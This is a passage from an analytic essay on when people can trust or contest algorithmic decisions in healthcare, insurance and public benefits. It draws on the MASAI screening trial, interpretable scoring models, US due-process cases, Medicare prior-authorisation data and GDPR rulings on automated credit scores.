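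If explanations don't justify trust, something else has to. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, say that a doctor is justified in believing a result when it comes from a process that is right most of the time. They imagine software that calculates chemotherapy doses. The doctor can trust a dose without following the calculation if there is good evidence that the software is reliable, which could come from four places:

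- Developers have compared its results with known solutions and with real data.
- The results do not depend on quirks of the model.
- It has a record of working, or failing, in earlier use.
- Experts in the field have assessed it.

They argue that a program that explains the software can't replace this evidence, because the program is usually opaque too and the doctor would then need a reason to trust it.

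Durán and Jongsma think a trustworthy result still leaves open what to do. Suppose a reliable model detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe. Another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both accept the prediction but need to argue about the treatment. The parents can join that argument without understanding the model.

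### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence for this view comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10.

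The researchers then waited two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a negative screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results. The detection rates in the table's top row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

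| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

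The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the comparison group had 93. The university announced fewer missed cancers in its headline, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The trial mainly aimed to show that AI support was not more than 20 per cent worse, and it did so narrowly. The best estimate was that the rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI support, with a plausible range from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher.

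The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening. AI support found about 1.4 more per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found within two years without AI. Some would have become dangerous later, and screening is meant to find those early, but others might never have done any harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Confirming this would require counting deaths over many more years.

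Even with these doubts, MASAI provides better evidence than any argument-based system has. It measured what happened to real women when radiologists used the software, while ROAD2H and ArgEval were tested only on invented patients.

The radiologists in the MASAI trial still read every mammogram, and one who doubted a mark could look at the spot and judge for herself. A nurse given a sepsis score has nothing similar to look at. The trial therefore gives good grounds for relying on opaque software where an expert can check its answer directly, but weaker grounds elsewhere.

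The results also apply to only one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with a newer one, using mammograms from women whose screening had found cancer. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of them, and the older one to 87.1 per cent. This is probably an improvement, but nobody has tested the newer version in the same kind of trial, and MASAI took almost five years from its first participant to its final results. Cinà and colleagues add that trials are expensive and often include unrepresentative patients. They see no need to choose between testing a model and understanding it, since developers who understand how a model works can reject it if it is implausible, before anyone pays for a trial.

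### Forty patients in a thousand

Software can be accurate on average and still fail for everyone in a particular group. Suppose a model recommends a treatment to 1,000 patients, and 40 of them have a condition that makes it unsafe. The model has no record of the condition. It is right about the other 960 and wrong about all 40, so its accuracy is 96 per cent. On Durán and Jongsma's account, a doctor who knows this accuracy rate is justified in believing each recommendation, including the 40 that are unsafe.

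Suppose the hospital could instead buy a model that makes 60 errors scattered at random. It is 94 per cent accurate, but it would be wrong about only two or three of the 40. If nobody can tell who the 40 are, the hospital should buy the more accurate model, because it harms 20 fewer people. But a nurse may be able to recognise the condition at the bedside, as Adam Hart recognised the catheter in Henderson, and errors with a shared cause are easier to catch than scattered ones. If staff caught 30 of the 40, only 10 errors would remain, and accuracy would rise to 99 per cent.

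Defenders of tested performance can reply that developers should test subgroups separately and keep monitoring the model after its release. If the records show who has the condition, a subgroup test will find the problem immediately. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes checks of this kind on Google's mammography software. In 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, the researchers found no systematic disparities between demographic groups. They then ran the software at 12 sites without affecting patients' care, and found the new data differed enough from the old to require a different threshold.

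Subgroup tests can't be run on a group that the records do not identify. If nobody records the condition, the 40 errors look like the ordinary failures of a model that is right 96 per cent of the time. Monitoring may miss them too, because it mostly detects change and the error rate stays at 4 per cent. If the model were moved to a hospital where 120 patients in 1,000 have the condition, its accuracy would fall to 88 per cent, which would expose the problem.

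Software is difficult to test on rare conditions even when the records are good. If one patient in 1,000 has the condition, a test on 1,000 patients has more than a one-in-three chance of including no one who has it. And if the software wrongly advises against a treatment, the error may never be discovered, as when a usable donor organ is discarded.

Objections from staff and patients can fill some of these gaps. A hospital that reviews the objections may notice that several concern the same unrecorded condition. It can then start recording that condition and test the model on patients who have it.

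### Models short enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, also distrusts explanations of opaque models, but she proposes to stop using such models for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) points out that an explanation matching a model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and nobody knows which cases those are. She wants developers to build models that people can understand directly, so that the explanation always matches how the model works.

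COMPAS, the tool that scored Eric Loomis, is her main example. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, yet three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicted new arrests just as accurately. This suggests that defendants gain nothing from the tool's complexity or secrecy, though it doesn't make the three rules good enough to influence a sentence.

Complexity also produces mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of answers, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 answers will contain an error, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three answers. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, though anyone could see the omission if the model were three written rules. She thinks commercial interest keeps such tools in use, because a company can hardly charge for predictions that people could make from a few lines of text.

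Reading a model can also reveal a dangerous rule before anyone uses it. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one readable model contained a rule that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the data because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. A test on past records would have confirmed the rule, since those patients had received the usual care, so recognizing the danger took someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma.

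### What people can dispute in a points score

Doctors already use many models of this kind. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, can cause blood clots that lead to a stroke. Anticoagulant drugs prevent clots but make bleeding more likely. To decide who needs them, European doctors add up the points in a score called CHA₂DS₂-VA:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 |
| High blood pressure | 1 |
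| Diabetes | 1 |
| Disease of the arteries | 1 |
| Previous stroke, mini-stroke or clot | 2 |
| Aged 65 to 74 | 1 |
| Aged 75 or over | 2 |

The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline recommends an anticoagulant for patients with 2 or more points, and recommends considering one for patients with 1 point. A 66-year-old man with high blood pressure scores 2, so the guideline recommends the drug. He or his doctor could dispute several parts of this result.

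The inputs may be wrong. Perhaps his blood pressure was high only at the clinic, because he was nervous, and is normal at home. Without the blood pressure item, he scores 1, and the drug becomes optional.

The score gives one point for high blood pressure, whether mild or severe, and adds points at age 75, although a patient's risk doesn't jump on that birthday. The profession can change the points, though a single doctor can't. In an example of global contestation, the 2024 guideline dropped the extra point that an earlier version gave women.

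The guideline's threshold of 2 points reflects a judgment that, at that score, preventing strokes clearly outweighs the risk of bleeding. A patient who fears bleeding more than most people may reasonably refuse the drug at 2 points.

A man of 60 might have cardiac amyloidosis as his only other illness. In this disease, abnormal protein builds up in the heart and makes clots much more likely. He would still score 0, because the score has no item for his disease. All his inputs would be correct, and changing the existing points or the threshold would not help him. A separate rule in the guideline recommends an anticoagulant for such patients whatever they score.

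For a patient like him, a readable score is as wrong as an opaque model with the same gap, but his doctor can see the gap in the readable score. If an opaque model used hundreds of measurements, including heart scans, she could not tell whether it had already allowed for the amyloidosis, so she would not know how far to adjust its estimate. Even with a readable score, she still has to look for the gap, and readers do not always do so. In an experiment that Ghassemi cited in her talk, people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see a model's formula.

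### How much accuracy simple models lose

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. Her claim is strongest for tabular data, in which each column has a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. When she helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Readable results then helped the team find mistakes in the data, and its most accurate final models were simple ones. Cinà and colleagues cite a readable model for predicting strokes that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods. Babic and colleagues, who otherwise defend opaque models, accept that complex models often have little advantage on this kind of data.

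Even a 1 per cent difference in accuracy can matter, since it means ten more errors per 1,000 patients. The simple model is still the better choice if reading it lets staff correct more than ten additional errors without introducing new ones. Comparing the two models on stored data can't show whether staff would do this.

Nobody can write a useful points score for the millions of pixels in a mammogram. Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains in accuracy with images. She thinks developers can still make image models partly readable, for example by having them compare a new image with past cases, but this falls well short of a formula that a doctor could check by hand. Babic and colleagues expect that requiring simple models would reduce accuracy for images and genetic data, and a less accurate reading of a mammogram can mean a missed cancer.

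Free text falls in between, because software can turn it into a table. Rudin's team did this with engineers' repair notes, and a language model can now do it with a doctor's notes. Even if the formula that uses the table is short and readable, the step that fills in the table is not. ArgEval's mistake about surgery for the 85-year-old man arose at this step. A doctor can catch such a mistake if the software shows her the extracted facts beside the original note.

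How much accuracy is worth giving up also depends on the decision. Babic and colleagues would accept an opaque model for detecting abnormal heart rhythms, where the patient mainly needs the right answer. They want a readable model with rules fixed in advance, even if it is less accurate, for deciding which patients with kidney damage get a limited number of dialysis machines, because a patient who loses a machine to someone else is entitled to know the rule used to choose between them.

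## The case for notices, hearings and appeals in insurance and benefit decisions

A patient can lose a dialysis machine by mistake even under a clear rule, for instance because a clerk entered someone else's test results. Knowing the rule won't help him unless he is told about the decision in time to challenge it, can see his file, and can appeal to someone with the power to reverse the decision. On the procedural view, these safeguards matter more than how the software works, because they can correct mistakes by computers and people alike.

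### What a fair procedure includes

The US Supreme Court set out most of the requirements in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City had been stopping welfare payments to people it thought ineligible and giving them a full hearing only afterwards. The court held that the hearing had to come first, because someone who lost her payments by mistake might have nothing to live on while she waited. The city owed her:

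- notice in good time, with the reasons
- a chance to put her case in person and question the witnesses against her
- permission to bring a lawyer
- an impartial decision-maker who had not made the original decision
- a decision based only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing, with reasons.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. The court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error, how much more procedure would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government, including the cost of hearings. It thought errors were less likely in disability cases than in welfare cases because disability decisions relied mainly on medical reports. A state that uses software to decide benefits could similarly argue that errors are unlikely, so people who want a hearing need evidence that the software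 makes them.

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that Americans should have a right to contest important AI decisions, including those of private companies. Such a right can be a broad standard, like the one in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or a set of detailed rules, like American law on credit card bills. Under that law, a customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, and the card company must resolve the dispute within 90 days and can't collect the money in the meantime. Because the company's deadline is fixed, the customer doesn't need a lawyer to work out whether the company has missed it.

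*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) collects proposals from the research literature for building such protections into AI systems and the organisations that run them. A reviewer needs the authority to change the decision, and more information than the software supplied. The organisation should record the model's state, the inputs and the decision rules behind each result, so that someone can reconstruct that result later. It should also compare human decisions with automated ones, since reviewers can be biased too.

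Alfrink and colleagues warn that appeals can shift the work of finding errors onto the people harmed by them, which is one reason to let representatives or groups appeal on their behalf. Their framework combines other people's proposals, and they have not yet tested it in practice. Better evidence for the procedural view comes from benefit systems that went wrong.

### Failures in public benefits

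Arkansas pays for carers who help elderly and disabled people at home. Until 2016, nurses used their own judgment to decide how many hours each person needed. The state then had the nurses fill in a long questionnaire, and software used the answers to sort people into groups, each with a set number of hours. Colin Lecher's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*, published by The Verge in 2018, describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy. Her care fell from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse could not tell her why.

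Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state, and the case revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. As a result, hundreds of people had received the wrong number of hours, usually too few. The mistake came out because lawyers could make officials and the software's designers answer questions, since no patient could have found it by checking her own answers. A federal court found the state's notices inadequate, and in 2018 a state judge struck down the new system because Arkansas had not properly consulted the public before adopting it.

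In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud by comparing what claimants and employers had reported. When the reports disagreed, it sent claimants a questionnaire, often through online accounts they no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The state could then demand the money back, plus a penalty of four times the amount, and collect the total from claimants' wages and tax refunds.

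The state later re-examined 62,784 of these fraud findings. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2018 that 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which staff played some part. Human involvement may have reduced errors, though staff may also have handled different kinds of cases, and the findings they contributed to were still unreliable. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

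The Dutch childcare benefits affair is harder to explain on the procedural view, because the parents had a right to object and to go to court. From 2013, the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that not having Dutch nationality raised the score, and that the officials were not told why a score was high. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority often reclaimed a whole year's allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

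Many parents objected, but some received files with pages missing or blacked out. For years, until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court also accepted the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, so an appeal could fail even when the judge understood what had happened. The government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry described the affair as an unprecedented injustice.

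### How many insurance denials people appeal

American health insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. The best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover about 33 million people who are over 65 or disabled. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the plans wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7 per cent. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of those denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those appealed. Insurers therefore reversed about 380,000 denials, while about 3.6 million were never appealed.

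Figures for 2025 are less complete. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that six large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 per cent of non-urgent requests and reversed 67 per cent of appealed denials. The six insurers cover 69 per cent of enrolment, and the figures exclude urgent requests, so comparing them with 2024 would be misleading. Federal rules did not require insurers to publish how many denials people appealed.

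An insurer's reversal rate covers only the denials that patients appeal, so a rate of 80 per cent doesn't establish what share of all denials are wrong. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of the denials, and the insurer reverses 80. If each reversal corrected a mistake, at least 80 of the 1,000 denials were wrong, or 8 per cent. Nobody has reviewed the other 900. If all of those were wrong too, the total would be 980, or 98 per cent.

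| | Denials appealed | Appeals reversed | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 10% | 80% | 8% | 98% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true share of mistaken denials well below the reversal rate. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can. Even the lower limit is uncertain, because a reversal doesn't always mean the denial was a mistake. KFF notes that the doctor may have left out a necessary document and supplied it on appeal.

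Reversal rates also depend on what happens after a plan rejects an appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which gives the plan a reason to consider the appeal carefully before rejecting it. Other markets have no automatic independent review, and insurers there reversed a smaller share of appealed denials: 47 per cent in privately managed Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in the marketplace plans that people buy for themselves.

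Narrowing the range requires examining denials that nobody appealed, as Michigan did with its fraud findings. The US health department's inspector general sampled prior authorisation denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Its 2022 report found that 13 per cent of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That share is far below the reversal rate, but if it held in 2024, more than 500,000 of that year's 4.1 million denials would have been wrong. The sample predates much of insurers' current use of AI, so the share may have changed.

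### The nH Predict lawsuit

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

His estate and other families sued UnitedHealth in 2023. They allege that the company used software called nH Predict to deny care, in breach of their insurance agreements. The software compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. A spokesperson for UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum told Becker's that the tool does not make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

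News reports often say that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Even if these numbers are accurate, the share of all denials that were wrongful could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent. The numbers are stronger evidence for another of the families' claims, that the company could expect almost nobody to appeal.

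*AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that the plan documents said clinicians would make coverage decisions. The families could therefore argue that software made the decisions in clinicians' place, even if its predictions were usually right. The newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool, show a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted number of days. It also says staff risked discipline for missing the target. If so, a clinician could have signed each decision without being free to disagree with the prediction.

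In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgment. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports that the court refused the families' requests for documents on staff incentives and the tool's financial benefits. In August, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) asked to add a defence based on the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. The families replied in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. The court had not yet decided whether the families' allegations were true.

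A lawsuit can force an insurer to disclose information that no appeal form would reveal. But Lokken needed care in 2022, and his estate was still arguing about documents four years later.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The government's own Medicare coverage seldom required prior authorisation until January 2026. That month, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, applies to 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain. Technology companies review the requests with AI, and a licensed clinician must make the final decision on any refusal.

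The companies must answer within 72 hours, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. On paper, doctors have several options. After a refusal, a doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes or discuss it with a clinician, as Forvis Mazars' *CMS WISeR Model* (2025) explains. She can also skip prior authorisation and treat the patient, but the company will then review the claim before Medicare pays it.

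In a June 2026 letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), members of Congress asked CMS for each state's approvals, refusals, waiting times and appeals. Much of what is known comes from internal CMS records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes secrecy about the pilot, obtained by suing the agency. According to these records, the companies missed the 72-hour limit for a significant number of requests and left one unanswered for 83 days. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved.

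*AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports an estimate by federal and company officials that 62 per cent of WISeR requests in Texas succeeded at the first attempt. Critics compare this with Medicare Advantage, which approves about 92 per cent of requests. Medicare's older prior authorisation programmes, which approved about 77 per cent in 2024, are a fairer comparison because, like WISeR, they cover a short list of services. Medicare Advantage plans review a much wider range of care, while CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected overuse. Texas still looks strict beside the older programmes, though some of its refusals may have become approvals after a second attempt.

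High approval rates can also mislead. A month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Approvals from that period would not be evidence of whether the treatments were necessary.

The companies also have a financial interest in refusing. Under CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, their pay is based on the spending their refusals avert, and they lose the payment if a denied claim succeeds on appeal. That safeguard works only if people appeal. In Medicare's older programmes, doctors and patients appealed 6.4 per cent of denials in 2022 and won 28.7 per cent of those appeals. At those rates, a company would lose its payment on fewer than two refusals in 100. CMS also cuts the pay of companies that are slow or inaccurate, but according to EFF, the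 records show that low quality scores reduce it by only 5 to 10 per cent.

James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness. Humata Health, which reviews Oklahoma's requests, refused the spinal procedure anyway and gave numbness as the reason. Doctors quoted in the report, which CBS News carried as *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, suspect AI of inventing such details. Humata's head said he had not heard of this happening. Whatever caused the mistake, Webb had a specific reason to answer and clear evidence against it, but he needed someone to read the file.

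The pilot has reduced treatment. A study in JAMA compared the six states with the rest of the country and found that steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent in the first six months and the other services by 19.5 per cent. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) quotes co-author Hannah Neprash as saying that the researchers cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The number of appeals won't show this either, because a doctor who stops offering a treatment has nothing to appeal. One way to find out would be to follow patients who went without treatment and compare their health with that of similar patients in other states.

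### Human review and the cases that reach it

American rules rely heavily on human reviewers. In 2024, CMS told Medicare Advantage insurers that they may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but that they can't end the care based on the prediction alone and must consider the patient's own condition. Since January 2026, insurers have also had to give a specific reason when they deny prior authorisation, according to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High*.

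Several states have passed their own laws, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Maryland and Nebraska forbid insurers to deny care solely on the basis of an algorithm. Arizona goes further by requiring medical directors to review each denial individually and exercise independent judgment, and they "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". These laws leave out many patients, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage or the health plans that large employers fund themselves.

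A ban on relying "solely" on software is also easy to satisfy, because a clinician who glances at a recommendation and signs it has technically taken part. Patients suing another insurer, Cigna, allege that its doctors rejected claims in batches, at about one a second. In October 2026 they asked a California court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

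Even when people review cases carefully, the software still has a good deal of influence. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and doctors, says the software determines which cases a clinician sees, and therefore which ones could be denied. She accepts that insurers' common claim that AI approves requests but never denies them is technically true.

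Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests. Its software approves 800 immediately and sends 200 to clinicians, who deny 60. Clinicians make every denial, but they can deny only the requests that the software sends them. Two patients might have the same illness and need the same scan, but only the first patient's doctor wrote a phrase that the software searches for. Her scan is approved immediately, while the second patient's request may be among the 60 denied. If it is, his denial letter will give the clinician's reason but won't mention the missing phrase.

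He can't easily challenge this, because an insurer is entitled to check some requests more closely than others. A regulator could detect the problem by having clinicians review random samples from both groups without knowing which group each request came from. If they would deny the automatically approved requests as often as the ones sent to clinicians, the software is not separating strong requests from weak ones. Sutter wants insurers to publish separate denial and reversal rates for the cases that software sends to clinicians. Both her company and patients would benefit from having those rates.

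### When software writes the appeal

Writing an appeal takes time, medical knowledge and some idea of what will persuade the insurer. Language models can now do much of this work. Fight Health Insurance, a free website founded by the software engineer Holden Karau, drafts an appeal from the details of a denial. Hospitals and billing companies use similar tools for batches of requests.

This could do more for patients than a better explanation would, since most denials are never appealed. It would also put pressure on insurers. If three times as many people had appealed in 2024, Medicare Advantage plans would have faced about 1.4 million appeals instead of 470,000. The reversal rate might well fall as people with weaker cases appealed, even if the quality of insurers' original decisions stayed the same.

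A generated appeal can also contain invented facts or studies that the patient may not notice, which gives the insurer a good reason to reject it. Insurers are also likely to use software to read and answer the extra AI-generated appeals.

Automating both sides of prior authorisation may be an improvement for routine requests. Sutter says that Ensemble and a national insurer have done this for radiology, so that an answer comes back within an hour, and that 92 per cent of requests succeed. The two systems use a set of fields agreed in advance. A patient whose reason for needing a scan does not fit any of these fields still needs a person to consider it.

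Alfrink and colleagues report one proposal for a second system that would check the first system's decisions from outside the organisation. A human would review any disagreement between the two. They also cite the legal scholar Claudio Sarra's view that no computer can handle a genuine challenge by itself, because it can explain how it reached a decision but cannot justify the decision.

### A hearing with nothing to answer

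People who favour argument-based systems can reply that the value of a hearing depends on the reasons discussed at it. If neither Tammy Dobbs nor the official hearing her case had known why the software cut her hours, she could only have repeated that she needed more care, even if the hearing had been prompt and the official had been sympathetic and had full authority to restore the hours.

Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, try to address this difficulty without opening up the model. They distinguish an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which shows that it was acceptable under the organisation's rules. A bank may explain why it refused a loan by saying "We considered your age." To justify the refusal, it would have to show that its policy lawfully takes age into account, for instance by requiring customers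 to repay loans before they retire.

In the formal dialogue, the organisation's representative and the affected person take turns putting forward arguments. Either side may begin with a claim without giving a reason, and the other can demand one by asserting the opposite. A reason links the conclusion to certain facts, and the other side can dispute those facts or offer a stronger argument for a different conclusion. Arguments based directly on the evidence are usually the strongest.

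One example concerns a loan for young people. The lender refuses an applicant because she is over 18. She answers that an exception covers unemployed people under 25. The lender replies that her identity card gives her age as 26. She loses the appeal unless she can show that the lender misread the card or find another exception. If the lender had been unable to answer her point about the exception, she would have won.

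This would have helped Webb, the radiologist in Tulsa. The reviewer would have had to point to evidence in the file that his patient had numbness, and the file contradicted that claim four times. It would also have helped Dobbs, because Arkansas would have had to show why someone with her needs should get 32 hours, and could not have given the computer's decision as the reason.

The dialogue is also harsh, because a person who can't think of a reply loses even if a good one exists. A lawyer representing Dobbs might have known what to ask, but an elderly patient on her own might have given up after the first answer. Dignum and colleagues describe a prototype that arbitrates such disputes automatically, but they give no results from people using it in disputes with real organisations.

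In the dialogue Dignum and colleagues propose, people could object that a decision is unfair or challenge the list of permitted arguments. But the organisation's policy and the law determine which arguments count, and the proposal does not specify when fairness should outweigh a rule. Before October 2019, the Dutch tax authority could have answered every parent's objection by citing its all-or-nothing rule and the court judgments that supported it.

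## What data protection and AI law require to be explained

A hearing is more useful if the organisation has to give its reasons beforehand. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, does the most to require this. It covers personal data in almost every field, so banks, insurers and benefits offices all have to follow it.

### Two articles of the GDPR

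Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the affected person can contest the decision, give her point of view and demand that a human intervene. When a law authorises the automation, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them. A borrower therefore has clearer rights than a benefit claimant, whose protection depends on what her national parliament wrote. If the decision uses health data, the organisation also needs the affected person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

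Under Article 15(1)(h), the organisation must, on request, give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision and tell her what consequences to expect. Only recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation. The articles do not, and recitals explain a law but are not binding. Legal scholars disagreed for years about whether the right existed.

They also disagreed about the word "solely". If an employee's signature on a computed score is enough for the decision to count as human, neither article helps the person affected.

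### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with the signature problem in December 2023. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

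The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The evidence was that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. On SCHUFA's view, only the bank had made a decision. That would have left the applicant with nobody to ask for an explanation, because only the agency knew how the score worked.

The ruling makes it harder to avoid the GDPR by having an employee sign off. If a European insurer held its staff to a prediction as closely as UnitedHealth allegedly did, the prediction would probably count as the decision.

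The ruling is harder to apply to software that only selects cases for review. In the earlier example, clinicians denied only 30 per cent of the requests the insurer's software sent them, well short of "almost always". The patient whose doctor left out the phrase the software searches for would probably have no right under Article 15(1)(h) to learn about it. It is still unclear how often people must follow a score before they count as drawing strongly on it.

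### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gives the fullest account of what an organisation must then explain. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that its trade secrets entitled it to withhold anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her a score and said that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

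That ruling was final, but Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing further. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying the company had already met its obligation. She then sued the city. The Vienna court appointed an expert to help establish exactly what the company still had to disclose to her.

He named four items as the minimum. To see what each would add, imagine a formula that gives points for age, address and recent moves, with a pass mark of 50. (The real formula is secret, so these figures are invented.)

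- **The personal data behind each factor.** CK is 29, lives in a certain district and has moved twice in five years.
- **The mathematical formula.** The company adds up the points for the three factors.
- **The value she received for each factor.** She got 20 points for her age, 15 for her address and 5 for her moves, or 40 in all.
- **The intervals within which people get the same value.** Everyone aged 25 to 34 gets 20 points. Two or more moves earn 5 points and one move earns 15.

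With these items, CK could repeat the calculation. She could see that one move fewer would have brought her to exactly 50, and object if the company had counted a renumbering of her building as a move. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the company really used that formula.

There was good reason to check Dun & Bradstreet's disclosure. According to the Vienna court, the disclosed score showed that CK's credit standing was very good, yet the phone company had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month because of the assessment it received. Either Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed something other than the assessment it sold, or it had left out whatever turned a good score into a refusal. Most false explanations are consistent with the outcome, so an affected person would rarely notice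 one.

### What the Court of Justice required

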